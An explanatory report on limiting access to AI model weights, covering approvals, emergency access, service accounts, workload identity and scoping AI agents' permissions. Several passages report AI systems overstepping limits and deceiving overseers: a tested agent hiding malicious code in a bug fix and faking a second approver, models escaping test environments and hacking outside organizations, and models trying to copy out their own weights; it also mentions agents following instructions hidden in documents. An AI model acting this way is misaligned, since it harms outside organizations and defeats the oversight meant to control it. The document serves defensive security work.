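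Habit is another likely cause. The 60 researchers make 240 requests a month, so each of the five approvers handles 48, or more than two every working day. Almost all of the requests are honest. An approver could go years without seeing one that should be refused, and could easily start approving requests without reading them. Barrett and colleagues give no figures on how often this happens, so their warnings rest on experience at Google.

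Evidence from a different kind of review suggests that reviewers miss some real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Someone approving access often has no such warning to consider, only the request and a plausible ticket.

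Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit all or some of the approvals. Auditing a random 10% of approvals gives a 10% chance of checking any single bad session. If a tight output limit means a theft takes 20 sessions, the chance of auditing at least one of them rises to 88%, though the auditor would still have to recognize the theft.

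A careful approver can also be deceived about what they are approving. A request for a two-hour session gives the purpose but not the commands that will be run. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer to have people approve specific actions, carried out through small, well-defined functions, so that the approver can be much more confident about what will happen. Code is harder to judge because a useful change can include a harmful line.

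In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one agent offered a real open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Public projects let almost anyone create an account, which a developer's internal systems shouldn't. But the same trick would work inside a company if one person or agent controlled two accounts that the approval system treated as belonging to different people.

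Attackers can also take over both people's computers. Barrett and colleagues point out that large organizations often give everyone the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. The 0.03% calculated above would then be much too low, because it is correct only if compromises are independent.

Barrett and colleagues propose three-factor authorization. The system shows each request on a separate, well-protected phone and goes ahead only if the person who made the request confirms it there. Malicious software on the laptop can't confirm a request on the phone, though it could still misuse a session after the researcher had confirmed it. The phone doesn't protect against a dishonest researcher, who would simply confirm the request, so they recommend also requiring approval from a second person.

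### Google's production access

Google's system grew out of concern about mistakes as well as attacks. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe two scenarios. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service on machines without user traffic but mistypes the name and shuts it down on machines in use. In the other, a malicious engineer or an attacker disrupts a service on purpose. Under Zero Touch Prod, every change to a live system has to come from automation, pass a software check in advance, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record.

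In the 2020 book, Google describes one of the tools it built for this, called Tool Proxy. Engineers send commands to the proxy because they can't run them directly on the servers. In the book's example, an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg, the software that manages Google's machines:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the group of administrators.
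3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a separate group of lead administrators.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

Except in emergencies, the servers reject administrative commands from anywhere else. Approving each command is stricter than granting a temporary session, because the approver sees the exact command and the engineer has no access left to run another.

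The proxy needs maintenance, and a mistake in its rules can let in the wrong person. Administrators can't work if it fails, so Google runs several copies. It is also an obvious target, so Google runs each command with the authority of the person who asked for it, and the proxy itself doesn't need powerful permissions. A credential broker is harder to protect this way if it can issue credentials for every role. Whoever controls such a broker can reach the weights, so its administrators belong on the access graph too.

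Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it had evaluated. The estimate supports the case against letting engineers type commands directly into live systems, but it doesn't measure how many thefts or break-ins the program would stop.

By June 2024, Google had also replaced permanent membership in production roles with what it calls access on demand. According to Google, an eligible employee requests temporary membership, gives a business justification and gets another authorized person's approval. Membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must refer to an ongoing emergency.

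Google says temporary membership in the most sensitive roles is extremely rare, and someone manually audits every grant. The auditor also looks for ways to make similar requests unnecessary, such as adding a missing function to the administrative tools. Proxies and automation therefore do most of the routine work, and temporary membership is a fallback.

Google made the change gradually for command-line access. It first logged and authorized all such access centrally, then took away most employees' ability to use it alone on live machines. Teams that always ran the same few commands got narrow functions for those commands, and teams with less predictable work got proxies that check each command.

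The hypothetical developer could use this approach for the staff who run its public service, whose tasks are fairly predictable. Researchers who regularly devise new calculations would need the flexible sessions more often.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service built for researchers. It sends each access request to the approvers named in the resource's policy, which can be strict or flexible. Access to storage that contained model weights required approval from more than one party, and grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed them.

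Employees who don't know which role they need may request a broad one that is sure to work. To encourage narrower requests, AccessManager also let employees search for a resource and used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles that would give access to it. The model could suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relied on the requester to catch the error, and on the approver if the role required approval. The suggestions may reduce excess permissions, but a tired approver might also trust one because it came from the company's own tool.

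The service didn't cover every route to the weights by itself. OpenAI also required approval from more than one party to merge code into the branch that deployed its infrastructure, which addresses one of the indirect routes. It said research sometimes needs exceptions, with other protections to compensate. The post doesn't give session lengths, the number of eligible staff or the rate of refused requests, so outsiders can't calculate how many account-hours of access the system removed.

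OpenAI was still working to reduce standing access in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says that the company had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. The changes came in the weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. The post doesn't mention AccessManager, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the service under that name.

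The same month, Anthropic also reported that a security effort begun in April 2026 had reduced the number of human and program accounts with standing access to any system holding its weights or customer data. It had already announced two-party control for the weights in May 2025. The two statements are compatible, because an account can have standing access to a system without permission to open the weights stored there. But such an account may offer an indirect way to reach the weights, and Anthropic didn't say how many remained.

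## Emergency access when the normal approval fails

A request for just-in-time access passes through a sign-in service, an approval program, a credential broker and a network. If one of them fails, nobody can get in, including the engineers who would repair it. A developer therefore needs emergency access, a prepared way around normal approval that raises an alarm and leads to a review. Engineers also call it break-glass access, after fire alarms with a pane of glass to break.

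### How a strict system locks out its own staff

A developer that removes too much standing access can lock itself out. Microsoft's guide to emergency accounts for Entra, its sign-in service, describes a company where every top administrator is only eligible for the role, activation requires approval, and nobody has named approvers. Approval falls by default to administrators whose roles are already active, but there are none, so no request can be approved. The invented developer would have the same problem if it made its four identity administrators eligible users and let only active identity administrators approve their requests.

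Microsoft lists more ordinary causes: failures of the sign-in provider, phone networks that stop delivering codes, and natural disasters. Barrett and colleagues add that a bad update can make the authorization system wrongly refuse many people.

A separate emergency route lets the normal one stay shut when the checking service doesn't answer. One alternative is to "fail open", which means letting people in during the failure, but Google warns that attackers can exploit this. In its example, a database of revoked credentials relies on a clock service and accepts any properly signed credential when it can't reach the clock. An attacker who floods the network links to the clock may then be able to use very old, revoked credentials for as long as the flood lasts.

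### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to *Facebook: We Disconnected Our Data Centers From the Internet* in the trade publication Data Center Frontier.

Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command run during routine maintenance had cut every connection in its backbone, the network that links its data centers. The command was meant to check the backbone's capacity, and a bug kept Facebook's safeguard tool from stopping it. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop announcing their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centers, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, the servers became unreachable even though they still worked.

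Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, which are hard to enter and contain hardware that is hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure entry procedures took extra time.

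Facebook had practiced for major failures with "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline. The drills helped its staff restart everything without a surge in traffic and power use that could have caused new crashes. But no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone, so the staff had not practiced gaining access without it. Facebook still defended its strict security, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

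Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had similar trouble more recently. InfoQ (2026) reported that circular dependencies had slowed its response to past outages. In a circular dependency, engineers need a tool to repair a system, but the tool depends on that system working. By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished a program of repairs that included new break-glass procedures.

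An incident described in Google's *Emergency Response* went better in this respect. A faulty configuration change repeatedly crashed many of the company's systems, and internal applications failed with them. Some on-call engineers thought the corporate network was down and moved to "panic rooms", secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. Barrett and colleagues explain that these rooms have extra physical controls because emergency access depends partly on a person's location.

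### Setting up an emergency route

Barrett and colleagues would generally give emergency access only to the engineers responsible for keeping services running. At the invented developer, that might be six senior on-call engineers. Executives don't need it, and Google warns that special accounts for senior employees, exempt from the normal ways of revoking access, are very attractive to attackers.

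Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, in case one fails. It suggests keeping their security keys in fireproof safes at separate locations and using the accounts only from a designated secure computer. The accounts should have a different sign-in method from normal administrator accounts, so that one fault doesn't disable both. For the same reason, Google says emergency credentials can't depend on the company's single sign-on service.

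The developer can split custody by putting the security key in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people able to open each. This makes misuse harder but also raises the chance that nobody can get in. If each custodian is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable only 81% of the time. A common cryptographic method avoids much of this problem by dividing a secret into three parts, any two of which can reconstruct it. At least two of three custodians are reachable about 97% of the time, and a thief still needs two parts.

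Emergency access can still involve two people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a second person's approval can serve as the emergency route for unusual actions. For example, two engineers in the same room can confirm a repair when the approval program has failed.

Every sign-in to an emergency account should set off an alarm immediately. Microsoft describes how to alert other administrators by email and text message. If those messages depend on the failed network, the developer needs another warning, such as a sensor on the safe with its own phone connection. The people responding also need another way to talk. Google points out that their usual chat service may be down or an attacker may be reading it, and that many phone systems now run over the internet.

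Time limits are harder to apply here than in normal just-in-time access. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" if they expire before the outage ends, and Microsoft says emergency credentials must not expire. The credential in the safe therefore has to be long-lived, but the invented developer could still limit the sessions it opens, for example by ending each one after four hours unless two people renew it.

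Microsoft also keeps the emergency account's powerful role permanently active, which is standing access even if nobody uses it for years. A developer with such an account therefore doesn't have zero standing access to the systems the account controls. The access graph should include everyone who can obtain the account's credential.

After each use, the developer replaces the credential, tests the new one, and removes any permissions granted during the emergency. Microsoft calls for a subsequent review to decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and to check the logs for whether the person's actions fit the authorized purpose. A written record lets later reviewers compare cases.

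Microsoft recommends drills at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Staff should first tell the security monitoring team about the drill, then sign in, carry out an administrative task, and confirm that the alarm works. They should also change a safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without tests, a company may learn during a crisis that its credentials have expired or its accounts are disabled.

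People can also fail under stress when using unfamiliar tools. Google therefore tries to keep emergency work close to normal work, for example by adding an emergency mode to the browser extensions its staff already use. A good drill should also switch off the systems whose failure it prepares staff for, in a test environment if necessary. If the sign-in service and network are running, staff can't learn from the drill that the emergency route depends on them.

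### Australia's rules for emergency accounts

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) gives rules for what it calls break glass accounts. The rules apply to systems at every level from unclassified to top secret.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| When to use the account | Only when normal authentication can't be used, and only for specific authorized activities |
| Testing | When the emergency method is first set up, whenever fundamental IT infrastructure changes, and after every change of credentials |
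| Credentials | Unique, randomly generated and at least 30 characters long |
| Storage | Physical credentials stay apart from the systems they open, except during sign-in |
| After someone other than the custodian accesses the credentials | The custodian changes them |
| Records | A central log of every use |
| Failed sign-ins | No automatic lockout, although other accounts lock after at most five failed attempts |

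The exemption from lockout prevents an attacker from disabling the emergency account by entering five wrong passwords. Guessing the password is still impractical because of its length. There are about 2 × 10^59 possible 30-character passwords using the 95 printable characters.

The emergency account is allowed only in narrow circumstances. If sign-in works but an approver doesn't answer the phone, the developer has to use a backup approver instead of the emergency account.

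The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a shared emergency account doesn't show who acted, and that the system may not produce logs. Staff therefore have to write down who used the account, why, and what they did. The rules on emergency access don't require a second person, an immediate alarm or drills at fixed intervals, so a developer protecting weights would need to add these.

### When staff use the emergency route for routine work

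If normal approval takes 40 minutes and the emergency route takes two, people with urgent work will be tempted to call it an emergency. Barrett and colleagues warn that emergency access can become routine and stop feeling urgent. Because it often skips safety checks, frequent use also increases the risk of mistakes.

A few monthly figures can reveal the problem. Suppose the invented developer records these:

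| Measure, excluding drills | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the emergency route | 2 | 15 |
| Uses with a matching incident | 2 (100%) | 6 (40%) |
| Uses without an incident, to restart the same stuck program | 0 | 7 |
| Other uses without an incident | 0 | 2 |

Each use of emergency access should match an incident on the same system at the same time, recorded by monitoring software or another person. Otherwise, someone could create an incident record to justify their own access. Even a match doesn't prove that the access was honest, because an attacker with the emergency credential could cause an outage as cover.

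The seven restarts in September suggest that staff lack a normal tool for restarting. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated emergency use for one task as a sign that the company should provide a safer way to do it. A restart tool would remove nearly half of September's emergency uses, and security staff could concentrate on the two that nobody has explained. Some Google teams review the past week's emergency uses at a weekly meeting.

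A month with no uses of the emergency route could mean that nothing failed, that the route no longer works, or that staff have found an unofficial one. The developer should also track the date of the last successful drill and how long it took to get in.

### Restoring a service without reading the weights

Most emergencies at an AI developer interrupt a service, and staff can usually repair it without reading the weights:

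| Failure | Emergency repair | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The approval program refuses everyone | Restore its last working rules | None |
| The network between data centers fails | Correct the router settings | None |
| The public service crashes | Run a tool that restarts it with an approved model | The program loads the weights, but the engineer can't read them |
| A weight file is damaged | Run a reviewed tool that replaces it with a copy from another approved site | The program makes a full copy, so the usual approvers must agree, by phone if necessary |

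Someone using an emergency account for the sign-in system could still reach the weights indirectly, as the four identity administrators could. The hypothetical developer could use separate emergency accounts for sign-in, the network and the public service, and give none of them the power to grant roles that use the weights. The storage system would have to enforce that limit itself, because someone who controls sign-in could also take over the account of a person who has such a role.

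Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may give certain people emergency access to sensitive information, such as all the encryption keys. These people might work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement. RAND was particularly concerned about this because such access bypasses many defenses and some of these people have little technical knowledge. At SL3, RAND requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen, even if this causes a significant delay. An emergency account that gave immediate access to the weights would break that rule.

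### RAND's rule on unrecoverable keys

At SL5, RAND removes the emergency route to the weights. Staff have no alternative means of access and nobody to whom they can escalate a request. If the password or security key is lost, it cannot be retrieved, and the data it protects is lost forever.

RAND also ranks security well above availability at this level. Staff must follow the security rules even when the system is down. For example, they must not connect an outside device to the isolated network to investigate a critical fault in a live service.

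The argument for this is that any recovery route for the owner could also serve an attacker who impersonates, bribes or threatens the people in charge of it. But if the invented developer encrypted its finished model and all 90 checkpoints with the same key, losing that key would destroy the results of the whole training run. Repeating the run would take another 90 days and, for a model like GPT-4, would cost about $78 million, according to a figure RAND cites. The new model wouldn't be identical, so the developer would have to test it again. Nobody could examine the old one, even if it had caused harm that needed investigating. A dishonest employee who couldn't steal the weights might still be able to destroy the key.

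The developer could reduce this risk by keeping a second protected copy under a different key, with different custodians, though the copy would give thieves another target. This arrangement seems compatible with RAND's rule, since neither key could recover the other. If each key independently had a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.01%.

RAND's report covers theft but not the protection of availability, so it doesn't compare the harm from having a model stolen with the harm from losing it. If a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, losing $78 million and three months of work may well be better than having it stolen. The case for accepting that loss is much weaker if the theft would mainly help a competitor.

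## Limiting what service accounts, training jobs and AI agents can reach

The approvals and time limits described so far apply mainly to people. A service account, the identity that a program uses, often has access around the clock because a training job has to save checkpoints at night, when nobody is there to touch a security key. One account that is always active accounts for 8,760 account-hours a year, more than the 5,760 for all 60 researchers at the invented developer once they work in two-hour sessions.

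### Why programs end up with more access than people

Service accounts can end up with broad permissions because an engineer setting up a new program may not yet know which files it will need. The program crashes if it has too few permissions but works normally if it has too many, so the engineer is tempted to give it access to the whole storage bucket. Engineers may later have several programs share the account to save effort, and the account then needs every permission that any of those programs needs.

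Service accounts also tend to outlast their purpose. When an employee leaves, the personnel office can tell the security team to close the employee's account. Nobody sends a notice when a program is no longer needed, and the engineer who set it up may have left. Deleting the program's account might break something no one remembers, so people leave it alone.

Many programs sign in with a fixed secret, such as a password in a settings file. Anyone who copies the secret can use it until someone replaces it, and replacing it means updating every program that depends on it.

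FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), part of the US government's security rules for cloud services that federal agencies use, calls for least privilege and just-in-time authorization "for all user and non-user accounts and services". It sets no maximum token lifetime.

### The old test application at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a break-in that depended on a forgotten program identity. A Russian state-sponsored group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard began the attack in late November 2023 by trying likely passwords on a limited number of accounts. One password worked on an old test account that had no second sign-in factor.

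From there the group took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. In Microsoft's sign-in system, an application is an identity with its own permissions. The attackers created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones a role that can open mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024. It said the group had accessed a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. In March, it said the attackers had used information from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

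The most dangerous permission on this path let the test application grant roles to other applications. An access graph would have shown this permission, but a list of who could read the mailboxes would not have. If a test program at an AI developer could grant roles that allow use of the weights, everyone who could sign in to the test system would effectively have access to them.

By September 2024 Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate directories of accounts and applications). Most of them may have been harmless, so the figures are better evidence of how many forgotten identities a large company can accumulate than of how many could have accessed a mailbox.

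### Workload identity and key release

A developer can get rid of many fixed secrets by having the platform that starts a job confirm which job it is. Engineers call this workload identity. Suppose training run 12 at the invented developer has crashed and has to resume from checkpoint 58, which is encrypted in storage:

1. A training operator asks the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, to restart the run with an approved version of the training code.
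2. The scheduler checks that the operator may start this job and picks a machine.
3. The machine loads the code. Its hardware calculates a fingerprint of what it loaded and signs a statement containing that fingerprint, using a secret key built into the chip.
4. An identity service compares the statement with the scheduler's record and gives the job a token that says "training, run 12" and expires after ten minutes.
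5. The job sends the token and a hardware statement to the key service. The statement includes a random number that the key service has just chosen, so an old statement won't work, and a public key that the job has just created.
6. The key service checks its rules. If they are met, it encrypts the checkpoint's decryption key with the job's public key, so that only this job can use it, and logs the release.
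7. The job decrypts checkpoint 58 and continues training.

The rule in step 6 might look like this:

```
RELEASE key for run 12, checkpoint 58 IF
  job.identity      = "training, run 12"
  job.resumes_from  = checkpoint 58
  code.fingerprint    is on the approved list
  hardware.type       is on the approved list
  hardware.firmware   is on the approved list
  statement.number  = number sent for this request
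OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

Nobody has to put a password in a settings file. A thief who copies the token can use it for at most ten minutes, and can't use it to get the decryption key on a machine that fails the hardware check.

A training job has to renew 10-minute tokens automatically, because a 90-day run would use 12,960 of them if it always held a valid one. But the job needs a token only when it reads or writes a protected file, so training can continue through a brief failure of the identity service. Canceling the token doesn't remove the weights from a running job's memory, so the developer has to stop the job to end its access.

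The hardware check adds protection against the people who run the platform. If tokens were the only check, the 15 cluster administrators might be able to make the platform issue one to a job they created. They can't forge the chip's signature, but they may still be able to read the weights in memory after the key service releases the key, unless the machine also uses confidential computing.

The approved list of code becomes as sensitive as the keys, because anyone who can add a fingerprint to it can get a key for their own program. A change to the list should therefore need two people. Every edit to the training code produces a new fingerprint, and 90 engineers may make many edits a day. The developer could instead accept any code signed by its build system, the software that turns reviewed source code into programs. This avoids updating the list after every edit, but then everyone who controls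 the signing key belongs on the access graph.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe. It may also leave out settings that the program reads when it starts. If one of those settings controls where checkpoints go, someone could change it to make approved code write them to the wrong place. The developer should include such settings in the fingerprint or block writes to other destinations in the storage system.

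### Minimal permissions for four workloads

Workload identity tells the storage and key services which job is asking. The developer still has to decide what each job may do, and four common workloads need quite different things:

| Workload | Weights it can decrypt | What it can write | What it can connect to | When its access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | The one checkpoint it resumes from | New checkpoints of its own run | Its training data, its logs and the other machines in the same job | When the job stops |
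| Inference server (runs the model for users) | One version of one model | Logs | The service that passes on questions and answers | When another version replaces it |
| Evaluation job | None | Test results | The query service for the assigned model and a closed test environment | When the tests finish, or after a day |
| Deployment pipeline | None | Encrypted, signed weight files at approved sites | The source storage and the approved sites | After each approved transfer |

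The training job is allowed to add checkpoints but not to change or delete old ones, because otherwise a bug or an attacker could destroy the whole run. For each checkpoint, the job can create a new encryption key, send it to the key service and delete its own copy. After that, it can't read the checkpoint unless the key service releases the key for a restart.

If training goes wrong and an engineer wants to go back to an earlier checkpoint, the engineer names that one in the restart request instead. Another program can delete checkpoints the developer no longer needs, but it doesn't have permission to decrypt them.

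These limits stop malicious training code from taking the run's other checkpoints, of which there may be 89, and the models from other runs. The code can still leak the weights it is training, because they are in its memory, so the limits on outgoing data have to guard against that.

An inference server needs less access to stored files, because it loads one model when it starts and may not need the storage system again for weeks. If the invented developer gave all its servers one shared account, a flaw in the server for its smallest model would expose all six model families. Giving each model version its own identity would limit the exposure to the model that server runs. To introduce a new version, the developer starts new servers with a new identity and shuts down the old ones, so no server needs permission to read both versions.

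An evaluation job sends questions to the model and scores the answers, so it doesn't need access to the weights. Evaluation code also often includes test suites from outside the company, which is another reason to deny it access. Tests that study the model's internals need the reviewed functions and should run under a separate identity.

Limiting which networks an AI agent can reach matters as much as limiting which files it can access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had hacked into the systems of three real organizations during security evaluations. An oversight letter from the office of US Rep. Casar identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April.

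According to the letter, the models "gained unauthorized access to the internet" through the outside testing company Irregular. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the models were "inadvertently given" that access. If Kelley is right, the test environment allowed connections it should have blocked, and blocking all connections except those to listed destinations might have prevented the incidents. If the models instead got past a working block, the developer would also need a stronger barrier around the test.

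The deployment pipeline carries the most data but doesn't need to read any of it. It moves an encrypted file and checks its digital signature to confirm that the release team approved it. The destination server requests the key directly from the key service, so a thief who takes over the pipeline gets 1 TB of data but can't decrypt it.

The pipeline that moves weights should act only on a list of current transfers, because a valid signature alone isn't enough reason to move a file. An old model version also has a valid signature, and the developer may have withdrawn that version because its safety training was weaker. Each new full copy still needs the usual approvals. This pipeline should also be separate from the one that installs server code, because someone who controls both could deliver a model together with a program that leaks it.

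### Whoever can submit a job can use its permissions

Anyone who can start a job under an identity can choose what that identity does. According to Kubernetes' guidance for administrators, anyone with permission to start programs in a namespace (a section of a cluster) implicitly gets access to the secrets stored there and the powers of any service account in it. This permission may look harmless in a list of roles because it doesn't mention the weights.

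Suppose 200 of the invented developer's staff can submit experiments to a shared namespace, and 70 of them are among the 110 people who can already reach the weights. If an administrator puts the training account in that namespace, the other 130 can run jobs under that account. The number of people with effective access rises from 110 to 240, even though nobody has changed the permissions on any weight file.

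The simplest fix is to give the training account its own namespace, where only training operators can start jobs. The scheduler should also check the submitter, the code and the identity the job will run under, all together. For example, an operator for run 12 may start the approved training code as "training, run 12", but not a personal script under that name. Ordinary experiments can run with the submitter's own permissions, or with fewer.

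Jobs can also extend access beyond the session that started them. If a researcher with a two-hour session starts a job that runs for three weeks and keeps its permissions, the session in effect lasts three weeks. The approver should see the expected length of both the session and the job, and the job's access should end on the approved date even if the job hasn't finished. When an employee changes teams or leaves, someone has to stop that person's running and scheduled jobs or assign them to a new owner.

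Sometimes almost anyone can submit a job. The job interface of Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines, originally accepted commands without a sign-in. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it meant Ray to run only inside a well-controlled network, but many users put it on the open internet.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for seven months and had compromised hundreds of them. Many of the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. But the clusters also held database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for other AI services, and Oligo said attackers could steal or alter the models running there.

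In November 2025 Oligo, which sells security products, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Those servers had not necessarily been broken into, but a job on an exposed cluster could use whatever secrets and permissions the cluster had. Requiring a sign-in on the job interface would have closed the easiest way in, and narrow permissions for each job would have reduced what an attacker could reach once inside.

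### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Business software also needs accounts, for example to read personnel records or manage staff laptops. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through such software. Cathedral did the work under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws.

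According to Cathedral, the agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours through other companies' administration, sales, personnel and IT software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, internal communications, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and that this access included business contact information for customers and partners and some basic user account records (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that they had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

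The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and breaking the program's rules by not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept data access to the minimum, in line with good research practice.

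Cathedral's list of what it reached doesn't include weights either. That agreement is weaker evidence for Anthropic's defenses than it seems, because researchers who deliberately limit what they open may stop before finding out how much they could reach. Neither side has named the products or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether an account with too many permissions was the cause.

What the agents found could still help someone who wants the weights. Meeting transcripts and internal messages may show who works on which model, and pay records may show who is unhappy with their salary. IT software that can install programs on staff laptops or reset sign-ins can be more directly useful. A developer should include the accounts of such products in its access graph, and use separate administration tools for the people and machines that handle weights.

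### Whose permissions an AI agent should have

A training job repeats the same few operations, so the developer can list the access it needs. That list is harder to write for an AI agent, because the agent chooses its actions as it works. Delaney and colleagues say that the models AI companies use internally often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and weights. Agents that automate AI research will also need extensive access to code and computing power.

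*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organizations should treat AI models as potential insiders. The memo, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, focuses on the US government, where AI models now run on classified networks. It defines an insider as anyone or anything that has authorized access and causes harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI models.

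Pistillo and colleagues list behavior researchers have seen in tests, including models trying to use a restricted tool covertly and to copy out their own weights. They caution that a model may not act this way in real use. They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which overstates the similarity for the purpose of assigning permissions.

A developer can give an agent permissions for one task and remove them an hour later, which would be too disruptive for an employee. But 50 agents that run the same model may all have the same fault, so the earlier calculation, which assumes each additional holder adds a small independent risk, doesn't apply to them.

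The developer must choose whether an agent uses the permissions of the person it works for or has its own. Using the person's permissions is easy to set up. The agent can't reach anything the person couldn't, but it gets all of the person's access, even for a task that needs only one file. If it also signs in as that person, the log doesn't show which of them acted.

An agent with its own identity leaves a clear record and can have fewer permissions than its user. But if many people share the agent, it can give some of them access they don't have themselves. Suppose an assistant serves the teams for run 12 and run 13, so it can use both sets of checkpoints. A researcher on run 12 could ask it about run 13 and get results they couldn't get directly from the storage system.

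The safer design gives the agent its own identity and allows an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. The agent's token identifies both. In this example, the assistant could use only run 12 when working for that researcher. The storage system has to enforce this limit, because telling the agent not to open certain files doesn't remove its ability to open them. The agent may misunderstand the instruction, or follow a different one hidden in a document it reads.

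### Scoping and ending an agent's access

The researcher who was investigating arithmetic errors in run 12 could hand the job to an agent with a grant like this:

```
agent      = agent 7, acting for researcher 41
task       = ticket 8841 (arithmetic errors, run 12)
may run    = reviewed functions on run 12, checkpoint 58
may write  = results folder for ticket 8841
output     = counts toward researcher 41's quota
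may not    = approve requests or change permissions
ends       = when the ticket closes, after 2 hours at most
```

The output line matters because it is easy to start many agents. If each agent could send out the 1 GB a month that RAND suggests for a researcher, 250 agents could remove the hypothetical model's four-bit copy in a month. All agents working for one person should share that person's quota. An agent that starts helpers should be able to pass on only part of its access, and the helpers' access should end when the agent's does.

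An agent that works for ten days with ten-minute tokens needs 1,440 of them, and nobody can usefully approve each one. Instead, a person can approve the task, its permissions and an end date, and let the credential broker renew the tokens until then. The broker should stop renewing them sooner if the ticket closes, the user loses the underlying permission or the security team sees something suspicious. If the agent needs another checkpoint, it has to request access from a person.

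The connections between agents and other systems need limits too. Many use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in late November 2026. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

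A connector with such a flaw can expose whatever its own account can reach, even if the agent's grant is narrow. A connector that only looks up tickets should therefore have an account that can only read tickets. If one connector uses a single account for tickets, code and checkpoints, a flaw in the ticket lookup may expose the checkpoints.

Agents also complicate rules that require two people. If an agent requests access for researcher 41 and the researcher approves it, only one person has taken part. The approval system should link every agent to the person it works for and treat them as one party. A change to code that runs beside the weights should also still need a second human reviewer. If an agent's review could replace a colleague's, any one of the 90 engineers who write the training code might get a harmful line accepted without involving another person.

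## Reviewing permissions, removing them and testing the limits

A researcher's session or an agent's grant expires after a few hours, but the right to request another often has no end date. Over the years, people keep permissions their work no longer requires, which security staff call privilege creep. A developer looks for these in access reviews, which are periodic checks of who has which permissions and whether they still need them. The developer also has to test whether its limits would stop a thief, because an accurate list of permissions doesn't show that.

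### How privilege creep happens

Suppose an engineer at the invented developer joins the pretraining team, moves to safety testing after a year, and later helps the public-service team for six weeks. Each new manager requests the permissions the engineer needs, but nobody asks to remove the old ones because nothing breaks if they stay. After two years, the engineer may have permissions for three roles and need only one of them.

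Groups inside other groups can hide a build-up of permissions. Suppose the group "checkpoint users" contains the group "run 12 team", and a manager adds 15 data specialists to "run 12 team" so that they get its emails. All 15 can now use the checkpoints, but the membership list of "checkpoint users" looks the same as before.

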